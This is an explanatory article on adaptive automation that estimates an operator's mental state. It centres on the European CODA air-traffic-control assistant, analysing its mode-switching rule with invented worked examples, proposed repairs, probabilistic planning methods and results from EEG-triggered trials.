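# Using and showing an operator's mental state in adaptive automation

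## What does it mean for automation to adapt to its operator's mental state?

Some automated systems estimate their operator's mental state, such as overload, tiredness or inattention, and change what they do in response. Researchers have built experimental versions for pilots, soldiers and air traffic controllers. Designers must decide how much the estimate should influence changes in the system's behaviour, and what to tell the operator about it.

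An air traffic controller is getting tired, and traffic is about to rise. Several aircraft will enter the controller's airspace in the next few minutes, two arrangements with neighbouring controllers are still open, and a pilot needs a routine piece of information. A software assistant could take over some of this work. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode of this kind for CODA, a European research project on such an assistant. The assistant can offer to take over a pending task and wait for the controller to agree. If it also has a reliable reading that the controller has little spare capacity, it may start the takeover itself and give the controller a short time to refuse. Either way, keeping aircraft apart remains the controller's job.

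### What the controller does, and what an assistant could take over

An en-route (or area) controller handles aircraft during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. The main part of the job is finding and solving conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft whose paths would bring them too close together, according to *The Area Controller* in SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference. In the high-altitude European airspace that CODA addresses, controllers keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to the project's concept document for the EU's air traffic research partnership, SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024). An executive controller works each block of airspace, or sector, with the support of a planner. A supervisor splits sectors when traffic grows and merges them when it falls.

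Separation work and routine work are hard to divide in practice. In an example from SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*, the executive notices that two aircraft will diverge after a certain point and asks the planner to arrange a direct route for one of them with the next sector, which the planner does. The executive waits until that aircraft has climbed above the other before clearing it onto the new route, then waits for safe separation from a third aircraft before clearing it to climb to about 40,000 feet. Arranging the route is support work, while judging when to use it is separation work. *Chapter 2. General Control*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also combines the two in its list of duties for radar controllers near airports, which starts with ensuring separation and goes on to include radios, handoffs, computer entries and marking flight strips.

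Veyrié and colleagues use a task's purpose to decide whether an assistant may help the controller with it. The assistant might help with changing a transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar), assigning a standard arrival route, handling routine weather information, or preparing a handover to the next sector. It might also suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but only the controller may decide on a speed change meant to keep two aircraft apart. The assistant also may not detect conflicts or help with any flight in a suspected conflict. Its remaining actions must have limited consequences, and the controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse them. The assistant therefore helps with conflicts only indirectly, by reducing routine work, which may leave the controller more attention for them.

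### From measurement to change

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks take up. A system has to infer it from signals such as brain activity, heart rate or eye movements, or from how the person is working, because no instrument measures it directly. A state estimate is the system's inference about the operator's workload, fatigue, stress or vigilance, with a stated confidence.

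Adaptive automation changes who does which task on its own initiative, while adaptable automation leaves that change to the operator. If a controller moves a task to the assistant's side of the screen, the automation is adaptable; if the software moves it, the automation is adaptive. Veyrié and colleagues call an arrangement hybrid when either side may start the change within set limits. The argument for letting the machine start the change is mostly about timing. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* that starting a change takes input, time and attention, which the operator may lack just when help would be most useful. But a change that nobody asked for can surprise or confuse the operator, or create extra work. Feigh and colleagues left open whether designers can avoid that.

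Leaving the assistant on all the time would remove the timing problem but worsen the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who watch automation instead of doing the work become less aware of the situation and less ready to step in. This problem gets worse as automation improves, because a more capable machine leaves its operator less to do. Adaptive automation can partly address it by taking over tasks only when the operator needs relief, so that the operator does them the rest of the time and stays in practice. But splitting a job between a person and a machine creates new work in monitoring, communicating and coordinating, and each handover adds to it. A controller who has to keep checking what the assistant is doing with a flight may not gain much from it.

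Feigh and colleagues describe an adaptive system as a loop, which has three parts:

- **Measurement** turns data from sensors and other feeds into assessments of the operator, the task, the machine and the surroundings.
- **Decision logic**, their "adaptations manager", combines those assessments and selects a change.
- **Adaptation** is the change itself, which the automation and the interface carry out.

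In their example, physiological signals indicate that the operator's workload is high. The decision logic compares this with the current tasks and the system's state, determines that the most important task is at risk, and passes lower-priority tasks to the automation. Once the operator has finished the important task, the logic returns the others. The loop then repeats. Because handing off tasks should lower workload, each new measurement partly reflects the last adaptation. Feigh and colleagues complain that earlier work focused on when to switch assistance on and much less on when to switch it off, although unexpected autopilot disengagement had already caused accidents.

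A trigger is the measured condition that starts an adaptation. It can be the operator's state, but also the state of the machine, events outside it, the progress of a task, or time or place. Airliners, for instance, hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing without measuring the pilot's state. Once triggered, a system can reassign tasks, or change when a task comes up, how it communicates with the operator, or how much information it shows. In CODA's concept document, the system might respond to a predicted overload by adding automation, requesting a split of the sector, or asking network managers to regulate the traffic.

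Most of this thinking goes back to the 1980s and 1990s. Feigh and colleagues place their work in the tradition of Rouse, who published a broad framework for "adaptive aiding" in 1988. In the early 1990s Parasuraman, Hilburn and others studied systems that alternated between manual and automatic control on short or long cycles, and asked whether the operator or the computer should control the switching. Byrne and Parasuraman discussed bodily signals as a basis for adaptation in 1996. By 2000 Prinzel and colleagues had used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to drive a system that lowered workload and improved performance on simple tracking tasks. Cockpit assistants of the 1990s took a different approach. One of them, CASSY, followed the progress of the flight and inferred what the pilot intended. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues,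 2025) counts it among the forerunners of today's assistants. The physiological approach was held back for years by sensors that had to be glued to the head and wired to a computer. In 2012 Feigh and colleagues still described most adaptive systems as experimental.

### Three separate design choices

Once a system can estimate an operator's mental state, designers still have to choose whether the estimate changes the automation, who decides on the change, and who learns of the estimate. Descriptions of these systems tend not to separate these choices. In the SESAR 3 JU concept document, for example, when a controller's mental state leaves the safe range, the system may activate extra support "and/or" communicate the controller's status to a supervisor or flow manager. These actions affect the controller very differently, because extra support changes the work, while a message to the supervisor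 gives a superior information about the controller.

The estimate of the operator's mental state can be the only trigger for a change in the automation, one input among several, or not an input at all. CODA's use of the estimate has changed. In the 2024 document, predicted unsafe mental states triggered the support automatically. Two years later, Veyrié and colleagues treat the estimate as an optional addition to traffic and task load, and the software disregards it when confidence in it is low.

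Under management by permission, the automation acts only after the operator agrees; under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. Either rule works equally well whether rising traffic or a fatigue reading prompts the change. The choice between them matters because handing a task to the automation does not automatically transfer responsibility for it. Woods (1996) used the term "authority–responsibility double bind" for the position of an operator who answers for an outcome but cannot control how the automation pursues it.

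Disclosure means showing the state estimate, or a message based on it, to the operator or someone else. If an assistant takes over a flight because the controller seems tired, telling the controller that reason is disclosure, but announcing only the takeover is not.

| Arrangement | Does the estimate change the automation? | Who decides on a change? | Who learns of the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
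| No state sensing | There is no estimate; traffic, tasks or time can still trigger changes | Operator or system | Nobody |
| Silent adaptation | Yes | Usually the system; the operator may still have to approve | Nobody |
| Display only | No | The operator, who may act on the reading | The operator |
| Selective disclosure | It may or may not | Operator or system | The operator or someone else, who gets a chosen part at chosen moments |

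Real systems do not always fit one row. AdaptiveCoPilot, as Causse and colleagues describe it, comes close to silent adaptation. It changes the visual, spoken and written guidance a pilot gets according to workload, which it measures with light-based sensors of brain activity. FOCUS, another cockpit assistant in their review, lets pilots watch their own heart data, which is display only, but it also pulses the cockpit lighting to slow their breathing. A third, FETA, tracks the pilot's gaze and plays a voice prompt, "check speed", if the pilot has not looked at the airspeed indicator for an unusually long time. This is selective disclosure without adaptation, because FETA takes over no task and tells the pilot only what to do, without showing an attention score. CODA's prototype combines adaptation with disclosure. It shifts flights between controller and software and shows the controller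 a small diagram of traffic, task load and mental state.

The distinction between adapting to the reading and displaying it also matters when interpreting evidence. If operators in a trial do better with a system that does both than with no system, we cannot tell from the trial which of the two helped.

### Sensor accuracy as a separate question

In CODA, the decision logic receives a label (low, medium or high) and a number for the confidence in that label, rather than raw brain signals. Another sensor could supply the same label without any change to the rules that use it. Veyrié and colleagues could therefore specify rules and screens, and discuss them with controllers, without validating the models that produce the label. Rauffet's thesis on cooperation between people and autonomous machines, *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), similarly separates research on detecting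 the operator's state from research on adapting the system.

Even a perfect sensor would not settle how a system should respond to an operator's mental state, because that also depends on the person and the work. Suppose a system could detect with certainty that a controller was tired. Taking tasks away might bring relief, or it might leave a tired person with nothing to do but watch a screen. Telling the controller might prompt them to ask for a break, or it might only add a worry in heavy traffic.

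Accuracy limits how much either use can help. A system that misjudges the situation gives the wrong help, or gives it at the wrong time. Feigh and colleagues imagine a pilot with a failed engine whose display offers routine weather updates instead of nearby landing sites. How much error a design can tolerate depends on what the system does with the estimate. A controller can decline a mistaken proposal with a moment's attention, but has to notice and undo a mistaken takeover. A false fatigue message takes the operator's attention even if the automation does not act on the estimate, and after a few of them the operator may stop believing the true ones.

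Accuracy can also vary within a single system, both between mental states and between assessing a state and predicting it. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that CODA used EEG to assess all four of its mental states reliably in real time, but that predicting them was harder. Forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, while those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. A design that acts ahead of time depends on forecasts, so these results support acting on predicted workload more than on predicted stress.

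### The CODA project

The CODA project (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) ran from 1 September 2023 to 28 February 2026 on a budget of about €2.15 million, of which the EU paid €1.93 million, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *CODA*, the official project page. It aimed to predict a controller's coming tasks and mental state from the traffic, and to shift work between controller and software before an overload occurred. The nine partners were Deep Blue, a company in Rome that coordinated the project, the French civil aviation school ENAC, the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the Spanish air traffic research centre CRIDA, the universities of Madrid (Politécnica) and Granada, the neuroscience company BrainSigns, Eurocontrol and the international federation of controllers' associations. Bonelli, who led the project, stresses that CODA is an "enabler" for other tools. It determines when an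 assistant should step in, and building the assistants was outside its scope. Its prototype allocated only whole flights, and four controllers tried it in a simulator in March 2025. The project set out to move from level 1 to level 2 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, so it ended with a worked-out concept that was still far from use in any control room. The partners put the possible breakthrough at 2028–2029 in their first periodic report to the EU, CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*. The concept also assumes that controllers will accept real-time monitoring of their mental state at work and that somebody will build reliable assistants for CODA to switch on, neither of which the project could ensure by itself.

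## How should an uncertain estimate enter the decision to change the automation?

The CODA team has published a full rule for setting the level of assistance based on traffic, task load and the controller's estimated mental state. Veyrié and colleagues give enough detail to work through the rule by hand. In several situations, the result differs from what their description says it should be, mostly because of how the rule uses the mental-state estimate.

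### CODA's rule

The rule picks one of three modes, which are levels of assistance that fix who may start, approve or cancel an action. In Manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a routine task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts the takeover itself, subject to a veto. Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because controllers might confuse a larger number, and an on/off switch could not distinguish offering to take over a task from taking it over.

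The choice depends on three indices. T describes the traffic, including the number of aircraft, how many are about to enter or leave the sector, and whether their paths converge. L describes the task load, which the software works out from logged events such as transponder-code changes and pending coordination with other sectors. M combines the controller's workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness into a single measure of mental state, and a higher M means the controller needs more support. Each index is rated 1, 2 or 3 (low, medium or high), once for the present and once for the near future. M also has a confidence figure.

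For each index X, the software combines the current value X_c and the predicted value X_p into a score:

S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

The weights w_c and w_p add up to 1, and a larger w_p makes the system respond more to forecasts. The overall score S is the largest of S_T, S_L and S_M. If M is missing, or confidence in it is below a set minimum, a confidence gate drops M, and S is the larger of S_T and S_L.

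Taking the maximum instead of an average keeps a light task list from hiding heavy traffic. It also makes each change easy to explain afterwards, since a log can record which index crossed which threshold. The drawback is that pressures do not add up, so a controller with medium traffic, medium task load and medium strain gets the same score as one with medium traffic and nothing else.

The score then moves the system between neighbouring modes:

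| Change of mode | Condition |
|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | S stays at or above the upper Light threshold for a minimum time |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | S stays at or above the upper Strong threshold for a minimum time, and a confident reading of M is available |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | S stays at or below the lower Strong threshold for a minimum time, or M becomes unavailable or uncertain |
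| Proactive-Light to Manual | S stays at or below the lower Light threshold for a minimum time, or M becomes unavailable or uncertain |

Hysteresis means using one threshold for raising assistance and a lower one for reducing it. It keeps a score that hovers around a single value from switching the mode repeatedly, which could take more of the controller's attention than the assistance saves. The minimum time, or dwell time, filters out short spikes. Veyrié and colleagues suggest waiting at least as long before reducing assistance as before raising it.

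Earlier CODA guidelines called for similar caution. Drawing on the research literature and a session with three former controllers, *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* (Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) recommended avoiding frequent mode changes and estimating the controller's state over a "considerable" period, though it added that the maximum rate of change still needed scientific backing. Such caution can delay help. If the software averages the state over two minutes and then waits another 30 seconds before acting, a three-minute peak is almost over when help arrives. Forecasts are supposed to make up for this delay.

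### One case in numbers

Suppose the current value has a weight of 0.6 and the prediction a weight of 0.4, and that S must reach 2.2 for Proactive-Light and 2.6 for Proactive-Strong. These numbers, like all the others in the worked cases below, are invented because Veyrié and colleagues do not specify the actual values.

Traffic is medium now and the forecast is high, so T = (2, 3). Task load is medium and should stay there, so L = (2, 2). The controller is under heavy strain, with no relief in the forecast, so M = (3, 3). The scores are:

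- S_T = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4
- S_L = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0
- S_M = 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.0

With a confident reading of M, S is 3.0 and the rule permits Proactive-Strong, so the assistant acts. If confidence in M is too low, S drops to 2.4 for the same traffic and controller, and the assistant has to ask because the rule permits only Proactive-Light. This is sensible because offering relief is a way to find out whether the controller needs it when the estimate is uncertain.

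The weights determine how far ahead the system can act. With 0.6 on the current value and 0.4 on the forecast, an index that is low now but forecast to be high scores only 1.8, so a predicted rush in a quiet sector triggers nothing until traffic picks up. For the forecast alone to reach 2.2, its weight would have to be at least 0.6. Because the formula uses one pair of weights for all three indices, the system would then also depend more on the weaker forecasts for stress and vigilance that Bonelli reported. M also has a single confidence figure for both its current and predicted values, so a designer who trusts the traffic forecast but doubts the stress forecast cannot express that. Separate weights for each index would fix this, as would a separate confidence figure for predicted M.

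The confidence gate applies to forecasts of the controller's state but not to forecasts of traffic and task load, which can also be wrong. According to CODA's *ATCO Tasks prediction model* (2024), the project's first method for predicting a controller's tasks was "not good enough" because of limited data. The team replaced it with a less ambitious method that was easier to explain. A bad task forecast can therefore increase assistance without any check on its reliability.

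### Where the rule goes wrong

Suppose a controller is tired but the sector is nearly empty. Traffic and task load are low, now and in the forecast, and a confident M is (3, 3). Because the formula takes the maximum, S is 3.0 and the system moves up to Proactive-Strong. But in the table that Veyrié and colleagues provide to explain the indices, a high M supports more assistance when traffic or task load also indicates demand, a condition the formula doesn't include.

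The difference matters because the assistant would take away what little routine work remains. The damage is limited because the assistant may still take only non-critical tasks. But M makes this kind of mistake likely, because it merges conditions that call for different responses. Overload is a reason to take work away, while poor vigilance in a quiet sector may be a reason to leave the controller with more to do. Marsman and colleagues treated overload and underload separately. The former controllers they consulted also said that some stress makes a controller more efficient, so under the guidelines CODA should distinguish effective from ineffective stress, which is impossible with a single number from 1 to 3.

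The result is odder in the opposite case, when traffic is heavy, T = (3, 3), and a confident reading shows that the controller is coping well, M = (1, 1). Traffic alone brings S to 3.0. Proactive-Strong also requires a confident reading of M, whatever its value, so the assistant may now take over tasks without asking. If the sensor were off, the assistant could only make offers. Evidence that the controller is coping well has therefore increased the automation.

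A designer could defend this by arguing that a controller in good shape is better able to supervise a takeover and veto it if necessary. That would require measuring whether the person is available rather than whether they need help. *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) describes a control system for a remote robot that used an ordinary webcam to judge the operator's availability, and took this into account when deciding whether to change the robot's level of autonomy. However, Veyrié and colleagues' worked episode for CODA reserves Proactive-Strong for a controller with reduced capacity as well as high traffic and task load, so the defence does not match their intention.

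The most serious problem appears when the sensor fails. In the first case, traffic is building and the system is in Proactive-Strong. When M drops out, the transition rules move the system to Proactive-Light and then, because M is still missing, to Manual. The minimum time applies to falls in the score, not to the loss of M, so both steps can happen without delay. S is now 2.4 from traffic alone, which is still enough for Proactive-Light, so after the minimum time the assistant returns and starts offering help again.

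What happens next depends on how a programmer reads "becomes unavailable". If it means the moment the sensor fails, the system stays in Proactive-Light. If it means the whole time the sensor is down, the system leaves Proactive-Light as soon as it enters and keeps switching between that mode and Manual. In the text around the rules, Veyrié and colleagues say that when M is missing, the system can either cap assistance at Proactive-Light or stay in Manual. The transition rules fit neither option, because under a cap the system should not fall to Manual, and under the Manual option traffic should not be able to raise it again. This is probably a drafting error, but software written from the transition rules would have the same error.

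The controller would meanwhile get routine work back as traffic peaks, and would have to find out which tasks the assistant had already started. Feigh and colleagues' warning about unexpected autopilot disengagement applies here. If confidence in M tends to drop when controllers are busiest, perhaps because they move and talk more, these failures would also be more common then. Marsman and colleagues assume that the controller always has the capacity to take everything back, and they ask that CODA never take on too much for this to remain true. This is hard to reconcile with CODA's purpose of adding help when capacity is short.

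### Repairs

A simple fix for the first two problems is to base the assistant's offers of help on traffic and task load alone, and to use M only to determine whether it may act without asking. With the same thresholds as before, Proactive-Light would require S_T or S_L to reach 2.2. Proactive-Strong would also require a confident S_M of at least 2.6. The table compares the two rules for a system that starts in Manual, assuming each condition lasts long enough to count.

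| Situation (invented values) | S_T | S_L | S_M | Rule as written | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic building, controller strained | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Strong | Strong |
| Same traffic, no confident M | 2.4 | 2.0 | none | Light | Light |
| Quiet sector, controller strained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Strong | Manual |
| Heavy traffic, controller coping | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Strong | Light |
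| Heavy traffic, no confident M | 3.0 | 2.0 | none | Light | Light |

Under the repaired rule, a strained controller gets no help in medium traffic, where S_T is 2.0. If that seems too strict, the threshold for offers could drop from 2.2 to, say, 1.8 when M is high. The strained controller would then get an offer in medium traffic but still keep all the tasks in an empty sector. A tired controller in a quiet sector may well need something other than automation, such as a break.

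When the signal is lost and traffic is high, the cap at Proactive-Light is the better of the two published options. The assistant would stop taking on new tasks without asking, but it could finish those it had already started or hand them back one at a time. It should also announce the failure. Marsman and colleagues want the interface to show that the system has failed and how this immediately affects the controller's tasks.

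The confidence gate needs the same protection against flickering that the score already has. It currently has a single cut-off, so even a brief dip in confidence below it ends Proactive-Strong at once. The system could drop M only after confidence has stayed below 0.6 for a while, and readmit it only above 0.7. It could also keep using the last good reading for a short time, which is reasonable for fatigue, because fatigue usually builds slowly, but riskier for stress, which can change within a minute. In either case the system would sometimes act on an outdated estimate, so a cautious designer would let an old reading support offers but not new takeovers.

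Nobody has tested these repairs, and CODA's simulator trial could not show whether they are needed. As Bonelli describes it, the prototype had a simple strategy with two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, the system assigned selected flights to itself, and the controller could take them back.

### A decision tree and 215 judgements

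The threshold rule is meant to run while the controller works. Veyrié and colleagues add two tools for checking and adjusting it beforehand.

The first is a decision tree. Three indices, each with a current and a predicted value, make six inputs. With three levels per input, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, too many for controllers to learn or safety analysts to review. The tree reduces them to a short set of if–then rules. It applies up to four tests in a row, such as whether predicted traffic is high, and ends in a recommendation to increase automation, decrease it or leave it alone. If every test has two outcomes, there are at most 16 endpoints, each covering about 46 combinations on average. An analyst can read 16 rules in a few minutes and strike out any that raise assistance because of M alone. Each path can also be shown to the controller as an explanation, since it lists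 the conditions that led to the recommendation.

This compression can group a rare but dangerous combination with dozens of harmless ones and give them all the same recommendation. The tree also cannot replace the threshold rule. Its inputs do not include the current mode or how long a condition has lasted, so it cannot prevent rapid switching. Veyrié and colleagues do not specify which labelled cases they used to train it, so it is hard to know whose judgement the 16 or so rules reflect.

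The second tool is a set of human judgements. Project partners, engineering students, student controllers and expert controllers filled in short online questionnaires that showed them combinations of traffic, task load and mental state. For each combination, they chose whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same. The questionnaires produced 215 samples, which would cover less than a third of the 729 combinations even if every sample were different.

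Veyrié and colleagues use the samples to adjust thresholds and find disagreements between designers and users, not as evidence that controllers would accept the result. This is right, because some of the respondents were helping to build the system, and choosing an answer in a questionnaire is different from living with the consequences in traffic. The samples could still help with the quiet-sector case. If most experts would leave automation unchanged for a tired controller with little traffic, the maximum rule is wrong by the project's own standard.

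### Weighing a weak estimate instead of dropping it

A confidence gate uses an estimate fully if its confidence reaches a cut-off and ignores it otherwise. If the cut-off is 0.80, a reading of "high strain" with confidence 0.79 has no effect, while the same reading with confidence 0.81 can change the mode. The alternative is to weight every estimate by how likely it is to be right and to consider how bad each possible mistake would be.

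A small example shows the difference. Let p be the probability that the controller needs relief. An offer saves 20 seconds of the controller's attention if they need it, and otherwise costs 5 seconds to read and decline. An automatic takeover saves 25 seconds if they need it, because they do not have to approve anything. If they do not need it, it costs 50 seconds of noticing, checking and undoing. The expected gains are:

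- offer: 20p − 5(1 − p)
- takeover: 25p − 50(1 − p)

Doing nothing has a gain of zero, so an offer is worth making once p exceeds 0.2. A takeover is better than an offer only above 0.9. A gate at 0.8 would therefore block a worthwhile offer at p = 0.5 and allow a takeover at p = 0.85, when an offer would be better. These figures are invented, and seconds of attention leave out most of what matters for safety. But as long as a mistaken takeover does more harm than a mistaken offer, the two should have different minimum confidence levels.

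Controllers can learn the gate, and auditors can check it. It also works with a less accurate confidence figure, because the figure only has to fall on the correct side of the cut-off. A rule that weighs probabilities needs a confidence of 0.9 to mean that the estimate is right nine times out of ten. If the software is routinely overconfident, that error will affect every decision made with the weighing rule.

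The example also leaves out how each change affects the next estimate. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a discussion of how people and groups of robots can share control, warns that performance can suffer if a system adapts to the current state without considering the likely consequences. CODA's forecasts only partly address this, because the rule does not compare what would happen after an offer with what would happen after a takeover.

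A standard way to plan under this kind of uncertainty is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a model of a situation in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state directly. The model contains the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for good outcomes. The software keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief in each new state s′:

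b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The system keeps a probability b(s) for each state s the operator might be in. After each action, it predicts how the state has probably changed, then corrects that prediction with the new observation. A common way to choose the next action is to calculate the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state, including later consequences, and pick the action with the highest average value, Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a). This differs from averaging the possible states and responding to the result. If an operator is equally likely to be at low or high strain, the average is medium strain, and the right response to medium strain may suit neither possibility.

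*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach with people. Online participants searched 15 simulated buildings in each of three missions, and before each building they chose light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot with 70% accuracy recommended which armour to wear. It could show the recommendation alone, with a bar for the sensed danger level, or with both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building. More information helped people catch the robot's mistakes but took longer to process.

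The software treated the participant's trust in the robot and their workload as hidden states, each either low or high. It inferred trust from whether people followed the recommendation and workload from how long they took to respond. Responses faster than about 1.2 seconds pointed to low workload. Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 196 participants and then let the software choose how much information the robot would show. A setting in the reward weighted correct decisions against speed. When both counted equally, the software never showed the thermal images. When correctness counted for 91% or 95%, the software showed the images to people who very probably trusted the robot too much.

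Two further groups, of 100 and 97 people, tried the adaptive versions. Always showing the images led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between constant low and constant high information on both measures, and the 91% version produced better decisions but slower responses than constant medium information. Designers could therefore use the method to choose a balance between speed and correctness, but it did not beat the fixed settings on both at once.

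Akash and colleagues also did not include a version that ignored weak estimates, so their work leaves open the choice between gating and weighing. Their software changed only the amount of information, not the division of tasks. It sometimes switched quickly between levels, but the data behind the model came only from missions with a fixed level, so the model did not account for any effect of switching. CODA uses hysteresis and dwell times to limit such switching.

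The approach also needs a lot of data. Akash and colleagues used 8,820 armour choices made by the 196 participants to estimate 48 transition probabilities, after simplifying the problem by assuming that trust and workload change independently. CODA's three indices have 27 combinations in the present alone. With three modes as the possible actions, a full model would need 2,106 transition probabilities, but only four controllers took part in the simulator trial.

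Designers can reduce this burden by treating only the controller's state as hidden, since traffic and current task load are visible. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses this structure for a robot that decides whether to ask its supervisor for assistance. The supervisor's trust is hidden, while the difficulty of the task and the outcome of earlier experience are known. *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024) is closer to CODA's problem, since it uses physiological measurements to divide tasks between a person and a robot. It learns its model from records of past missions. These never cover every situation, so its planning allows for the possibility that the model is wrong.

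*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) estimates trust, workload and perceived risk in partly automated driving as sets of possible values instead of detailed probabilities. It can work with occasional, irregular measurements. A system like CODA could use these sets to apply a cautious rule, where the assistant takes over a task only if that would be acceptable for every state still in the set, and otherwise asks the operator.

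Planning can produce a policy simple enough for controllers to understand. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot that collected objects while they tracked a target on a second task. The researchers modelled how trust and performance on the second task changed over time, and calculated when the robot should ask for help. They found that it should never ask on easy objects, and should ask on difficult ones only when trust is below a threshold. That threshold falls as the person does better on the second task. In trials with people, this policy outperformed a greedy one, which considers only the immediate payoff. CODA's designers could use planning in the same way to calculate thresholds in advance and publish them as rules that controllers can learn and analysts can check. They would first need far more data on how controllers' workload changes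 after the assistant takes a task away.

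## What have trials found when the system acts without showing the estimate?

The best argument for silent adaptation, in which nobody sees the state estimate, is that overloaded operators have no attention to spare for a message about their overload. They would have to notice the message, decide whether to believe it and work out what to do about it while traffic was building. Silent adaptation also doesn't rely on operators to ask for help, which would require them to judge their own condition. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) cites evidence that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they estimate their own workload and performance.

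The drawback is that the operator may not know why the work has changed. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) points out that automation that switches on and off without notice can look unreliable. It describes an earlier experiment by Crocoll and Coury, in which people coped better with unreliable automation when it gathered and analysed information than when it recommended decisions. A system that doesn't show its estimate may therefore cause fewer problems when it changes the display than when it changes the advice.

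### Support for busy controllers

The best-known air traffic trial changed only the display. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò and colleagues (2016) tested twelve student controllers finishing a three-year course at ENAC. ENAC, Deep Blue and BrainSigns took part in the research and later became partners in CODA.

Each student handled two 15-minute simulated traffic scenarios. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five, and the researchers left the transition out of their analysis. In one scenario, an EEG workload index could switch on support, while in the other the software only recorded the index.

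The software calculated the index from nine electrodes and averaged it over 30 seconds. Beforehand, each student worked through three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic, which the software used to set a personal threshold. It could tell the easy and hard samples apart about 75% of the time. When the index rose above the threshold, the radar screen changed in four ways:

- It hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector.
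- It suppressed alerts that were not critical.
- It highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio.
- It marked collision warnings with a shrinking box instead of a blinking colour.

When the index fell, the screen returned to normal. The students kept all their tasks throughout.

Support switched on more often in heavy traffic than in light (p = 0.04, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). Without support, the workload index was higher in heavy traffic than in light. With support available, that difference disappeared, and the index in heavy traffic was lower than without support (p = 0.04). The students also took less time over actions such as changing a flight level or passing an aircraft to the next sector (p = 0.045 on a combined measure). They rated their own workload lower with support, but the difference was not significant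 (p = 0.068).

This is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers made seven comparisons with twelve people and tested each one separately at the usual 0.05 threshold, which several only just met. They measured speed at the screen, which is only an indirect measure of how well someone keeps aircraft apart. The main evidence of lower workload also comes from the same index that switched the support on. If a less cluttered screen changed brain activity for some reason unrelated to workload, the index would still indicate lower workload. Aricò and colleagues also present a graph in which one student's index drops after the support switches on. The support switches on when the index peaks, and a fluctuating index will usually drop after a peak anyway, so the comparison of whole scenarios is more informative.

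The students could see the screen change, but none of the four changes displayed the index. The paper does not specify whether the students knew what triggered the changes. Aricò and colleagues mention one earlier trial in a realistic setting, in which Abbass and colleagues used EEG and traffic indicators to adapt the workstations of four air traffic experts for 50 minutes. The experts rated their performance higher with adaptation, but the difference was not significant.

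### Returning work to inattentive controllers

MINIMA, a European project on the out-of-the-loop problem, gave controllers more work based on an estimate they were not shown. *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) describes its trials in November 2017 with 15 Italian controllers, 13 of whom provided usable data. The controllers watched a simulation of a future airport's airspace in which software managed the arrivals. They were supposed to step in only for conflicts or emergencies.

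Each controller completed two 45-minute runs with about 100 aircraft in each. In the baseline run, the level of automation stayed high. In the adaptive run, the software scored the controller's vigilance from EEG every 30 seconds and reviewed the scores every five minutes. If vigilance had mostly been low, it reduced the automation, so the controller had to manage some of the traffic by hand and watch a larger area. It restored the automation once vigilance was high again. The adaptive system could also point out aircraft that the controller had not looked at.

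In training, the controllers had practised with both levels of automation while the experimenters switched between the levels by hand. The training was also meant to familiarise the controllers with the vigilance-based system and build their trust in it, but they learned the purpose of the experiment only after it had ended. Berberian and colleagues do not say whether the controllers knew that a vigilance score was changing their work.

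Controllers spent significantly less of the adaptive run in low vigilance (p = 0.0027), and their average vigilance score was higher (p = 0.042). They also looked at new aircraft sooner. During periods of high vigilance, the average delay before the first look was 249 seconds in the adaptive run and 354 seconds in the baseline run. The eye-tracking result is useful because it does not depend on the EEG index. But manual work and prompts about unwatched aircraft both make controllers look at aircraft, so faster looks do not necessarily mean better attention in general.

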